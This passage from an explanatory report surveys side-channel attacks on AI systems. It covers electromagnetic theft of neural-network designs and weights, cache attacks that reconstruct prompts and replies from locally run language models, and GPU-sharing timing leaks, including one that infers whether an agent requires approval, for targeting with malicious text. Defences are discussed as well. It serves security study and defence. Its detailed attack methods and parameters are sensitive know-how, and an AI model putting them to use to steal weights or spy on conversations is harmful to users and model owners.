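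Earlier attacks usually trained a classifier on known designs and failed on new designs. Kurian and colleagues recovered one layer at a time. They ran layers with known settings on the same device, recorded the emissions, and kept the settings whose signal best matched the victim's. They then used the recovered layer to test candidates for the next one. If each of 50 layers had 1,000 possible settings, this would take at most 50,000 comparisons, whereas trying every combination would take 10¹⁵⁰.

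The attacker needs physical access to the Edge TPU device and must be able to run their own models on it. The researchers removed its fan and heat sink and scanned the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find the best place for a probe. A competitor could buy a product and do the same, but the attack doesn't work over the internet. The Edge TPU is a much simpler target than Google's data-centre chips, and the attack covers image networks and other simple networks, not language models.

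NC State reports that the researchers told Google about the vulnerability. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to protect existing Edge TPUs.

### From the design to the weights

Copying a model requires its weights as well as its design. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that stolen weights can be the entire product, because a competitor can run the model at little extra cost.

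Electromagnetic attacks can recover weights because a chip's energy use depends on the numbers it processes. When a new result replaces an old one in a register, each bit that changes uses energy. Suppose a register holds 0, and the chip multiplies an input of 3 by an unknown weight and stores the result there. A weight of 5 gives 15, or 1111 in binary, which changes four bits, while a weight of 4 gives 12, or 1100, which changes two.

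One measurement is too noisy to tell these cases apart. The attacker therefore repeats the calculation with many known inputs and predicts the number of changed bits for each possible value of the weight. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the predictions are easy to calculate.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) used this method to recover weights from small Nvidia GPUs designed for devices such as robots. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended it to Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that specialise in matrix multiplication. Tensor Cores do many calculations at once, which makes any single one harder to detect. But they also multiply the same weight by several inputs together, so Horvath and colleagues predicted the combined signal:

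predicted signal = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

The Hamming distance (HD) is the number of bits that differ between a register's old and new contents. The sum covers 16 results that depend on the same weight.

The researchers placed a probe next to the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer running a two-layer image network, and recovered all 288 weights of the network's first layer. They needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings on average (the paper gives both figures), compared with millions for *BarraCUDA*. When they combined signals from three points in the calculation, they identified one weight after about 10,000 recordings.

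Recovering the weights this way depended on choosing the inputs. Each result combined four weights, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero and recovered the weight applied to the fourth. An attacker who couldn't choose the inputs would have to guess all four weights together, from 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) combinations.

### A language model from one metre away

Horvath and colleagues also measured emissions from a GeForce RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, while it ran Meta's Llama 3.2 model with about 1 billion parameters. They put an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass, and tuned a radio receiver to the chip's clock frequency. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model generated.

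Recovering weights was much harder. In three of the model's weight tables, the researchers assumed they already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. The correct value ranked first in one table and fifth and twelfth in the other two.

The experiment shows that some information about weights reaches the antenna, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting it isn't yet practical. An attacker who didn't know the other seven weights could face up to about 2⁴⁴, or 18 trillion, possibilities for each weight. Keeping the number even that low requires holding some inputs to the calculation constant while varying others. This is hard to do with a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't set individually. Setting inputs to zero fails for the same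 reason.

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model by current standards, has over 3 million times as many weights as the layer recovered from the Jetson. One set of recordings can help recover many weights, but the attacker has to repeat the calculations for each one.

Horvath and colleagues suggest that a thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Someone who already has the public model would need only the new weights. There can still be millions of these, and the researchers didn't demonstrate such a theft.

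Metal shielding would stop the attack from working at a distance, but someone with a probe next to the chip could get around it. Protection against a nearby probe depends on changing the calculation, for example by shuffling the order of operations or mixing in random values. The more recent *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses emissions to recover prompts and replies rather than a model's design.

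There are probably easier ways to get the weights of a large model in a data centre than measuring emissions. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes that fully reconstructed neural networks by recording data on the connection between a server's main processor and its GPU. They also describe ways to copy GPU memory directly. Weights stay unencrypted there even on Nvidia chips with confidential computing, a set of hardware protections against the server's operator. An insider who could get an antenna or probe close enough to such a server might be able to use one of these methods to copy the weights instead of inferring them one by one.

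## Recovering conversations from models run on one's own computer

Many people run a language model on their own computer for privacy. The prompt and the reply never cross a network, so an eavesdropper has no packets to measure and no AI company keeps a copy. But the model still shares the computer with other programs. LeftoverLocals exposed replies through GPU memory, and more recent attacks recover them through the processor's caches.

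### Looking up a token in a table

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released *I Know What You Said* in May 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference that August. Their attack exploits the first thing a model does with a token. A model can't calculate with words, so it replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists are the rows of one large table, and the token's number determines which row the model reads. Row t begins at

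start of table + t × D × b

where D is the number of values in a row and b is the number of bytes per value. If D is 4,096 and b is 2, each row takes up 8,192 bytes. A processor cache usually loads 64 bytes at a time, so the attacker can tell the rows apart and identify the token from the row.

Reading a row takes almost no arithmetic, so most local software does this step on the main processor even when a GPU does the rest. It also tends to map the model file directly into memory instead of making its own copy. If a spy program opens the same file, the operating system gives both programs the same physical memory, and the spy program can use Flush+Reload to see which rows the software has just read.

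Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only eight tokens:

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | I | sick | feel | . | well | again | you | not |

If the model replies "I feel sick again.", the spy sees reads of rows 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and can recover the sentence by looking up each row's token in the table. The reads come in the right order because the model feeds each new token back in before it produces the next one. In one of the researchers' tests, the model generated about 100 tokens a second, so the reads were about 10 milliseconds apart.

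If the user had typed the same sentence as a prompt, the model would have processed all five tokens together. The spy would detect reads of the same five rows within about a millisecond, in no reliable order. This would reveal the words but leave 5! = 120 possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20-token prompt. The burst of reads is still useful because it shows where the prompt ends and the reply begins.

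### Repairing the readings

The spy sometimes misses a read or records one that the model never made. Because the model produces tokens at a regular pace, their timing helps to reveal both kinds of error. If the spy misses "sick" in the example, the gap between "feel" and "again" is 20 milliseconds, so a token is probably missing. If it wrongly records "well" halfway between two real tokens, the result is two gaps of 5 milliseconds, so one of the recorded reads is probably false.

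The timing doesn't show which word is missing or which one to delete, so the researchers trained a language model to correct the text using each token and the time gap before it. They made the training examples from ordinary chatbot replies by giving the tokens evenly spaced times with slight variations, deleting some tokens and adding random ones, so they didn't need recordings from the victim's computer. A second language model used the corrected reply to put the scrambled words of the prompt back in order.

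Recent Intel processors caused another problem. When they find a list of memory addresses, they load the data at those addresses in advance, predicting that the program will read it next. The spy kept such a list, which led to about 5.6 million false readings a second. The researchers solved this by storing each row's distance from a starting point instead of its address.

### Accuracy on prompts and replies

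The main tests used five models with about 3 billion to 10 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The models ran in llama.cpp on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 3060 GPU. The table shows averages over all the test conversations.

| Measure | Replies | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Character-by-character similarity | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Cosine similarity in meaning | 0.987 | 0.980 |
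| Counted as successful | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two cosine similarity figures. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if its cosine similarity was above 0.77, a threshold they based on a survey of 100 people.

The success rate for prompts is a poor measure of what the cache readings recovered. When the second language model received only the recovered reply, without any of the prompt's words, it succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% when it had both. The readings mainly helped with the wording, raising character similarity from 55% to 76%. The words of long prompts were much harder to put in order. For prompts that averaged 209 tokens, character similarity fell to 32% on one model, but 96.4% of the reconstructions still counted as successes.

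The results for replies are much stronger evidence of a leak. Words of equal length, such as "liver" and "sleep", look the same in encrypted traffic but have different rows in the embedding table. Unusual words are also recoverable. One reconstructed prompt correctly contained the name "freddy krueger", which wasn't in the training data.

In a smaller test with 20 samples, the attack worked on all ten programs that the researchers tried when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine when it used a GPU. The nine included the popular programs Ollama and LM Studio. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which looked up the embeddings on the GPU. The attack also worked on Windows 11 and on two other Intel processors, but the researchers didn't test AMD or Apple chips.

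The paper describes the spy as stealthy because it never contacts the model. However, the published pseudocode runs 15 threads that constantly check memory. A user might well notice that much activity, and the paper doesn't report how heavily the spy loads the processor.

### How many tokens to watch

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used Flush+Reload on the same kind of table. They show why a spy may not be able to watch the whole vocabulary. A language model constantly moves large amounts of data through the cache, which can push out a row before the spy checks it. Each extra token on the spy's list also makes every round of checks longer.

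If one check takes 0.2 microseconds, a spy program that monitors 100 tokens can check each one every 20 microseconds. A program that monitors 32,000 tokens can check each one only every 6.4 milliseconds and will probably miss many reads. Monitoring the shorter list detects those 100 tokens more reliably but misses all others. *I Know What You Said* divided the vocabulary among 15 threads, which would cut the time to check all 32,000 tokens to about 0.43 milliseconds and may partly explain its better results.

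A short list works well when the secret uses few different tokens. From a single reply, Adiletta and Sunar recovered 80–90% of an API key, a password-like string that programs use to access online services. For English text they recovered up to 40% of tokens, but this may reveal much less than 40% of the meaning because the most common tokens include many words like "the" and "of". If the model gives the same reply to the same prompt several times, the spy can watch different tokens each time and eventually recover the whole reply.

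### Watching numbers turn back into text

A model outputs a series of token numbers, which software on the main processor must convert into readable text. *Detokenization Leaks*, released in September 2026, exploits this step. It comes from researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Microsoft, including Weiss and Mirsky, who had worked on the 2024 attack on encrypted chatbot replies.

The researchers wanted an attack that worked wherever the embedding table was stored. They argue that when a model fits entirely in GPU memory, its embedding table is there too, and the earlier attacks can't reach it. This seems to conflict with the 2025 tests, in which nine of ten programs were vulnerable at their default settings with a GPU. But the 2025 paper doesn't report how much of each model was on the GPU, so the tests don't show whether the argument is right.

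The software converts token numbers using another table, which lists the text of each token. Each program has its own copy of this table in private memory, so Flush+Reload can't monitor it. The attack uses the noisier Prime+Probe instead. The spy watches the processor core's innermost cache, which on the tested computers has 64 sets. If the table starts at the beginning of a standard 4,096-byte block of memory, token r uses the set

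set = ⌊((r × E) mod 4,096) / 64⌋

where E is the size of a table entry in bytes and the brackets mean rounding down. With 32-byte entries, token 100 uses set 50, because 3,200 / 64 = 50. Token 101 uses the same set, and so does token 228. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 500 of them share each set.

The innermost cache belongs to a single core, so the spy has to run on the same core as the model's software. Many processors let two threads share a core, a feature that Intel calls Hyper-Threading, and an ordinary program can usually request a particular core. To time its measurements, the spy uses Flush+Reload to detect when the conversion code runs, which is normally in a shared library. In a simulation, this detected 97.7% of 1.2 million conversions with no false alarms. On one of the test computers, the best period for measuring the cache began 8 microseconds after detecting a conversion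 and lasted 15 microseconds.

Even with this timing, the researchers could identify the exact token from a single measurement less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted tokens with similar cache patterns into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate a sequence of groups into text. Each group provides at most 6 bits of information (log₂ 64), so the language model has to use context to select among many possible words.

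To learn the groups, the spy needs examples from the victim's own server. Local servers such as Ollama accept requests from other programs on the computer by default, so the spy can ask for known text and record the cache patterns. About 250 requests to repeat chosen words, which took six minutes, were enough for a success rate above 55% on opening segments. Ordinary questions produced a similar result but took about 7,650 requests and three hours. The patterns change when the server restarts, so the spy then has to collect new examples and train again. Training took up to six hours for the model that reconstructs opening segments and four days for the one that handles later text.

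### How well the text survives

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to compare each reconstruction with the original and judge whether the attack had succeeded. For general conversations, it judged the attack successful on 26–62% of opening segments and 57–87% of whole replies, depending on the computer, software and model. For medical conversations, the ranges were 34–85% and 60–93%. The attack did better on Phi-3-mini, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, than on Llama 3, which has about 128,000 and therefore more tokens in each cache set.

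The judge was lenient enough to accept a sentence in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi", although the rest of the sentence was mostly correct. For code, the paper says the judge checked whether both versions did the same thing, but the judge's instructions in the appendix require only a similar topic, structure or set of tools. Still, the attack recovered some text exactly, including, in the best cases, 18% of opening segments in general conversations and 36% in medical ones. Fewer than 1% of complete general replies were exact.

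Most of these tests also left out some difficulties of a real attack, because the researchers had recorded cache patterns for individual tokens and then combined them to match existing conversations. When they attacked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, running on a local model, success on opening segments fell from 62% in the equivalent controlled test to 30%. Success also fell to 38% with the same model on a newer Intel processor. The OpenClaw result is the best guide to what an attacker could expect in practice.

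| | *I Know What You Said* | Adiletta and Sunar | *Detokenization Leaks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Rows read from the embedding table | Rows read from the embedding table | Cache sets used when token numbers become text |
| Main requirements | Embedding table in main memory, shared with the spy | Embedding table in main memory, shared with the spy | A shared core, shared library code and access to the local server |
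| Text exposed | Prompts and replies | Replies | Replies |
| Main result | 94.8% character similarity for replies | Up to 40% of English tokens, or 80–90% of an API key | 30% of opening segments accepted in the live test |

The results in the last row use different measures, so they don't rank the attacks precisely. But an attacker who can share the embedding table clearly gets a much better signal.

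### Why not just read the chat history?

An attacker who can already run a program on the victim's computer may have much easier ways to recover conversations than a cache attack. On a typical desktop, a malicious program can often open the user's files, including any unencrypted chat history, and may also be able to take screenshots or record keystrokes. These methods give the exact text without any training. On a computer with one user and few restrictions on programs, an attacker therefore usually has little need for a cache attack.

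The objection that an attacker could use simpler methods is weaker when several people share a machine. The operating system normally stops one user from reading another's private files, but both may have permission to open the same model file or use the same local server. Adiletta and Sunar give the example of an employee who spies on colleagues' conversations with a model on a company server. In that case, the cache attack gets around the file restrictions that would block the simpler methods.

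Sandboxed apps, which the operating system keeps away from other programs' files, may be unable to carry out these attacks. A sandbox that blocks access to chat history may also block access to the model file and the local server, which the attacks need. *I Know What You Said* suggests that a spy program could be published in the Microsoft Store because it uses only legitimate operations, but the paper doesn't report a test of this. Adiletta and Sunar suggest that a browser tab might also spy on a local model. This would require a different technique because web pages can't directly use the processor command that clears data from the cache.

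### Defences and the maintainers' response

The simplest defence against attacks on the embedding table is to stop sharing the model file's memory. In llama.cpp, the `--no-mmap` option does this by making the program load its own copy. According to *I Know What You Said*, this made loading about 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies of the model were running. The option doesn't help if the operating system merges identical data, so that feature has to be off as well. A more selective defence is to let only approved programs share the file's memory, but the researchers found that local model software didn't offer this.

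Moving the embedding table to the GPU also prevents the attack, as the failed attempt on Transformers shows, because the GPU's caches are separate from the main processor's. Attacks on GPU caches exist, but the researchers expect them to give a less precise signal. Neither measure prevents the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, which doesn't use the embedding table.

For that attack, the researchers suggest restarting the server often or rearranging the text table while it runs. Both make the attacker collect new examples but don't remove the leak. Turning off core sharing stops the spy from watching the innermost cache but reduces performance by 25–35%. Requiring a password for the local server would make it harder to collect examples, though the researchers don't consider this.

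A more thorough solution is to make the memory accesses independent of the token. The simplest way is to read the whole table every time and keep only the row that the model needs. For an embedding table with 32,000 rows of 8,192 bytes, that means reading about 262 MB per token, or 26 GB a second at 100 tokens a second. This is about half the theoretical memory speed of the main test computer in *I Know What You Said*. The text table, with 32-byte entries, takes up only about 1 MB, so reading all of it for each token would add very little memory traffic.

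In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts as software split them into tokens inside a protected virtual machine. The attacker was the cloud company that ran the hardware. The recovered prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The researchers then built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they describe the slowdown as acceptable. Protecting a whole conversation would require doing the same for the embedding lookup and the conversion back to text.

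The *I Know What You Said* team reported the problem to the developers of the affected software and said it was working with them on fixes. The *Detokenization Leaks* team notified the maintainers of llama.cpp and Hugging Face's software. Neither paper describes any change the maintainers made in response.

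## Leaks between customers who share data-centre GPUs

A data-centre GPU is expensive, and one customer's work often doesn't keep it busy, so some cloud providers divide a GPU between several customers. Each customer can then run programs on hardware that is also processing another customer's prompts. LeftoverLocals depended on such hardware failing to clear its memory. Other attacks work even when the memory is cleared, because an attacker can time their own program and detect when another customer's work slows it down.

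### How providers divide GPUs

Programs that share an Nvidia GPU take turns by default. A scheduler on the chip gives each one the whole GPU for a short time slice, as Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026). This wastes capacity if a program needs only part of the chip. An option called Multi-Process Service lets several programs run at once, but they share caches and memory.

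Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is meant to separate customers more strictly. It splits a GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own arithmetic units, section of the L2 cache (the GPU's largest cache) and connections to GPU memory. A provider can also give each customer a whole GPU in a server that holds several. Fast links called NVLink often let these GPUs exchange data.

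| Arrangement | What a customer has alone | What customers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The whole GPU, but only during a turn | Everything on the GPU, at different times |
| MIG partitions | Arithmetic units, a section of the L2 cache, connections to GPU memory | Some smaller circuits on the GPU, the driver, the main processor and its memory |
| Whole GPUs in one server | Everything on the GPU | Links between GPUs, the driver, the main processor and its memory |

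The driver is the software that runs on the main processor and controls the GPU. Customers share a driver when the provider separates them only with containers, because their programs then run on the same operating system.

When two customers' requests together exceed the capacity of a shared part of the GPU, one of them waits. A spy program repeats a small task and records how long each repetition takes. Slow repetitions suggest that another customer is active, and their pattern depends on what that customer is running. The attacker usually trains a classifier on recordings of known models, and it can identify only those models.

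Researchers often also build a *covert channel*, in which two cooperating programs use the delays to send each other messages. Its speed indicates how much information can cross the boundary between customers when both sides cooperate. A victim, who isn't cooperating, will usually leak much less.

### Timing a neighbour's turns

Kim and colleagues' spy program times an empty loop on the GPU. Suppose a time slice lasts at most 2 milliseconds and the loop needs 2.5 milliseconds. The GPU has to interrupt the loop once, and may run the neighbour's program before resuming it. If the loop finishes after 4 milliseconds, the neighbour's program ran for about 1.5. By repeating the measurement, the attacker gets a list of how long the neighbour's turns lasted. The two programs don't have to compete for a cache or for memory.

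The researchers used these lengths to identify which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training. The F1 score averaged 94.4% over three generations of Nvidia GPUs. The average fell to 85.9% when a fixed number of additional programs ran on the GPU, and to as low as 50.2% when the number varied.

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the same timing method to learn whether an AI agent's hidden instructions tell it to ask for approval before a consequential action, such as deleting a file, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who plans to trick agents with malicious text would prefer those that don't ask.

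The setting affects the timing in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. Changing the instruction at the start of the prompt alters the model's internal state, so the same task can activate different experts. The software in these tests ran each expert as a separate piece of work, and the spy could detect the difference.

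The attack identified the setting with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two settings) of 94.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. It still scored 88.8% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so the agent's behaviour would not have revealed the setting.

These tests made the attacker's job easy. The attacker knew both possible settings and the exact task, and had recorded the timing of each combination in advance. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third customer used the GPU. The spy raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. MIG would not have helped in two of the three sets of tests, because the spy and the agent were in the same partition.

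### PAGE404: memory that moves across partitions

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, described two leaks between MIG partitions on Nvidia's GH200. This module joins a 72-core processor to a GPU with a very fast link, and the GPU can read the processor's memory directly. That is useful when a KV cache outgrows the GPU's own memory, but those reads are slower. The GH200 therefore moves frequently used data to the GPU automatically:

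1. The GPU counts how often its programs read each 2 MB region of the processor's memory.
2. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver.
3. The driver copies the most recently read 64 KB page of that region into GPU memory.
4. Later reads of that page are much faster.

MIG doesn't divide the counters or the driver, and each of them leaks.

The GPU has only 256 counters, arranged in 8 sets of 32. If a program needs a counter and the set it would come from is full, the GPU takes one from another region and the old count is lost. A spy can read one of its own pages 254 times, wait, then read it twice more. The page moves to the GPU if its count was kept during the wait, and stays where it is if other activity took the counter. This is very similar to a Prime+Probe attack on a processor cache, with counts in place of cached data.

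By watching all eight sets, the researchers could tell which of ten small GPU programs a victim was running, with an F1 score of 94.5%. But they had changed the victim's programs to keep data in the processor's memory. A model that fits entirely in GPU memory would rarely use these counters, so a spy would see little.

The second leak works even if the victim doesn't use the counters. The driver also launches kernels, allocates memory and handles memory errors for other customers, and these tasks can delay it in copying a page. The spy reads a page 256 times to request a move, then counts how many more reads it can make before the page arrives. The count is usually 20 to 30 on an idle machine, and a higher count means that something delayed the driver.

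A page that has moved to the GPU can't trigger another move, so the spy needs a fresh page for every measurement. It also has to leave gaps between the pages it uses, or the driver will predict that it is about to use the neighbouring pages and move them early. With these adjustments, the spy could take about 17,000 measurements a second.

The table shows how well this second leak identified what a victim in another partition was running. The first three results are F1 scores, and the last is accuracy.

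| Victim's workload | Possible answers | Best result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample GPU programs | 25 | 93.6% | 4% |
| Standard test programs on the main processor | 25 | 89.0% | 4% |
| Language models | 20 | 93.7% | 5% |
| Language models on another provider's server | 20 | 72% | 5% |

For the last row, the researchers trained the classifier on a GH200 at a research facility and tested it on one rented from the cloud company Lambda. It scored 72%, far better than guessing, so the patterns aren't specific to one machine. But an attacker would do better by collecting examples on the victim's kind of server.

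The second row is surprising because those victims didn't use the GPU. The paper attributes the slowdown to a lock that the driver needs before it can look up a page. But it describes the lock as delaying the driver when the *same* program is changing its memory, which doesn't fully explain how one customer's program slows down another's.

All 20 language models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters. The test on Lambda's server also relied on the burst of activity when a program loads its model. A commercial service usually loads a model once and keeps it running, so a spy who arrived later would miss that burst.

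### Estimating the number of tokens

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how much text a model had processed. They ran 20 short prompts through Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and used the delays to identify when the program shut down. The running time grew roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a linear formula could estimate the token count from the running time.

The spy's estimates were wrong by an average of 4.6 tokens. The totals ranged from 23 to 146, and always guessing the middle value would have given an error of about 42 tokens, so the spy clearly learned something about the totals.

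The attack mostly measured the length of the reply, because the replies ranged from 9 to 128 tokens and the prompts only from 8 to 18. The paper's abstract, however, describes it as estimating the length of the prompt. The test recordings also seem to have come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so the result may not carry over fully to new prompts.

The precision would probably be much worse on a commercial service. In the test, each additional token took about 0.3 seconds, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to about 1.5 seconds. On a server that produces 50 tokens a second, a 1.5-second error would be about 75 tokens. The researchers also assumed that the model handled one request at a time. A busy server processes many requests together and doesn't shut down after each reply, so the spy would have no clear end point to find.

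The covert channels also indicate how reliable each leak is. The channel that used the counters carried about 8,500 bits a second with a 1.5% error rate. The one that used driver delays carried about 8,100 with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs because the sender couldn't fully control how busy the driver was.

A more precise attack may be possible, though the researchers leave it to future work. One counter covers a 2 MB region that can hold pages from both the spy and the victim. The researchers say that a spy with a page in such a shared region could estimate how many times the victim read its own pages there, to within 5%.

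Nvidia would have to give each partition its own counters to fix the problem in hardware. Separate drivers would fix the second leak, and Nvidia's virtual GPU software provides them, but not for Arm processors like the one in the GH200. Separate drivers might not be enough, though. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another 2026 attack, MIGraine, that detected a neighbour's memory errors even when each partition was a separate virtual GPU.

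### A leak in the partitioned cache

MIG is supposed to separate several parts of the GPU, including the L2 cache. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026; not the team that audited prompt caches) tested the cache separation on an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. They confirmed that one partition can't push another's data out of the cache, which rules out Prime+Probe.

However, they found that *memory barriers* affect every partition. A barrier makes a program's earlier memory operations take effect before its later ones. A barrier in one partition also slows down a certain kind of memory read in the others. AI programs rarely contain barriers of their own, but launching a kernel triggers one. By timing its own reads of this kind, a spy can tell when its neighbour launches kernels.

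A language model launches kernels in a pattern that depends on its design, so the researchers could identify the model. Prefill and decoding also have different patterns, so the spy can time each phase and estimate the number of input and output tokens separately, which PAGE404 didn't do. The two counts together can hint at the type of task. For example, summarisation has a long input and a short output. The researchers also identified which of several known datasets a neighbour's program was analysing.

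*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes a similar weakness found earlier in MIG, a covert channel through a store of recent address lookups that the partitions shared. But Gu and colleagues say that earlier studies dealt with the first generation of MIG or with parts that its guarantees never covered, and that theirs is the first cache attack to work between partitions.

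### Leaks between separate GPUs

A customer with a whole GPU doesn't share the chip with anyone, but the GPU is still connected to the rest of the server. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022, presented at a computer architecture conference in 2023) described the precursor of the attacks that exploit these connections. A spy on one GPU used NVLink to reach the memory of a second GPU, which let it carry out Prime+Probe on that GPU's L2 cache.

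The paper notes that the older multi-GPU machines lacked MIG, and suggests that operators watch for unusual traffic on the links. Newer hardware makes the attack harder. According to the 2024 survey, the H100's larger cache gives a spy more to fill and monitor, and its confidential-computing mode may stop programs from reaching another GPU's memory this way.

*NVBleed* (2025), from a team that included all three of PAGE404's authors, targets the links. It found that Nvidia lets ordinary users read counters of NVLink traffic. These counters help a spy because delays on a link are noticeable only when traffic is heavy. Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that an earlier attack from the same group had to saturate the link, which gets harder as links get faster. The link inside the GH200 carries 900 GB a second.

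Customers can affect each other even when their GPUs aren't linked. Both GPUs exchange data with the server's main memory, possibly through the same *memory controller*, the circuit that manages access to the memory chips. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* shows that a spy can detect another GPU's traffic by timing reads of its own data in main memory. In one test, a read normally took 845 nanoseconds. Traffic from another GPU added 336 nanoseconds when it used the same controller and 0.3 nanoseconds when it used a different one.

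The signal depends less on how much data the neighbour writes than on how many pages it writes to. Before a GPU can write to a page in main memory, another circuit has to look up where that page is, so writing to many pages causes many lookups. These lookups also go through the memory controller. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned off the lookup circuit.

The spy could rank replies by length with a correlation of at least 0.95 when it could tell one request from the next, which it did for only six of nine freshly started victims. The correlation was lower, at 0.71 to 0.80, when replies ended naturally instead of at a length the researchers had set. On most models, the attack was no better at sorting replies into short, medium and long than a simple measure of how busy the machine was.

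The spy was even less reliable at recognising refusals. Its balanced accuracy reached 95.5% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but on a 14-billion-parameter model it was 65% in one run and 82% in another, and in a third run the spy couldn't separate the requests.

The attack works only if the victim's GPU writes to main memory steadily, as it does when a model is too large for the GPU and some of its data is kept in main memory. With vLLM and a common add-on that stores KV caches in main memory, the transfers came in short bursts and the spy did no better than chance. Requests also had to be about two seconds apart. Unlike most of the other attacks, this one needs other traffic in main memory to make the signal large enough, although the spy can create that traffic itself.

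### What a neighbour can learn in practice

None of these attacks recovered a prompt, a reply or a model's weights. The cache attacks on local models revealed more because they could tell tokens apart. Competition for a driver or a memory controller shows only that some work is taking place and how long it takes, so two replies of equal length from the same model can look the same to the spy even if they are on different subjects.

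An attacker who knows which model a company uses can still look up the model's known weaknesses or prepare inputs designed to fool it. If a service sends easy and hard questions to different models, identifying the model would also indicate how hard the question was.

The attacker must first run code on the same hardware as the victim, which large providers may not allow. Trail of Bits reported in 2024 that Amazon and Microsoft usually gave each customer a whole GPU, which would prevent attacks that depend on time slicing or MIG. Large commercial chatbots are also unlikely targets, because their models typically fill several GPUs. The people most exposed are probably those who rent part of a GPU from a smaller provider, or who share a company's or university's machines with colleagues they don't fully trust.

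### What confidential computing protects

Some providers offer *confidential computing*, which protects data while a program is using it, even from the company that runs the server. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine and blocks the provider's software from accessing it. Before sending secrets, the customer can use *remote attestation* to check that the expected program is running on genuine hardware (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026).

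Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to the GPU. Data is encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. Data inside GPU memory isn't encrypted, as Jain and colleagues pointed out when discussing stolen weights.

Encryption and access checks stop an outsider from reading the data but don't change when the work happens. An encrypted model still launches kernels for each token and sends data through a memory controller. A neighbour whose work has to wait as a result can measure the delay. TLS has the same limitation. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leaks during token-by-token generation among the open problems of confidential computing. TDXRay, the attack on prompts inside a protected virtual machine, is a practical example.

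Confidential computing can still make some attacks harder. Gu and colleagues note that it turns off Nvidia's performance-measuring tool, although their attack only needs a timer. Without MIG, a protected environment also takes up at least one whole GPU, so no other customer can compete for it. That benefit comes from not sharing the GPU rather than from encryption.

The harder case is a protected environment that occupies a single partition. Nvidia lists this as an official option in its documents and says that the design mitigates cache attacks. *Behind Bars* casts doubt on that claim, but the researchers couldn't test this setup because Nvidia hadn't yet released the driver for it.

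### How Nvidia and the cloud providers responded

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia on 30 June 2025. The company acknowledged the report, asked for a three-month publication embargo, and lifted it on 13 October. The researchers also told AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature that they had been unable to test.

Nvidia acknowledged the PAGE404 findings too, but said it didn't consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The results do show a coarse leak, but the attack goes through the counters and the driver, so it doesn't need the customers to share a link. Even a coarse signal between partitions also falls short of the hardware isolation that Nvidia advertises for MIG.

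Much less is known about the cloud providers' views. Nvidia is the only company that Nazaraliyev and colleagues mention notifying. Google, Amazon and Microsoft received a report about *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an attack that alters GPU memory instead of observing delays, and Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

Providers can reduce some of these leaks without waiting for a fix from Nvidia. In the tests on main memory, placing customers on GPUs that use different memory controllers removed nearly all the signal. The provider has to know which GPUs use which controller, and the method doesn't work on a server with only one.

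## Could these leaks have been foreseen?

Nearly every leak described so far has a close precedent outside AI, and most of the precedents were public more than ten years before the AI version. In a podcast in December 2025, McDonald and Bar Or called *Whisper Leak* an old idea in a new setting. Bar Or gave the example of early Google search, where an eavesdropper could tell that someone had typed "Z" rather than "E" because fewer results came back. It is harder to settle whether anyone could have predicted a particular leak, or how much it would reveal.

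### Phrases in encrypted phone calls

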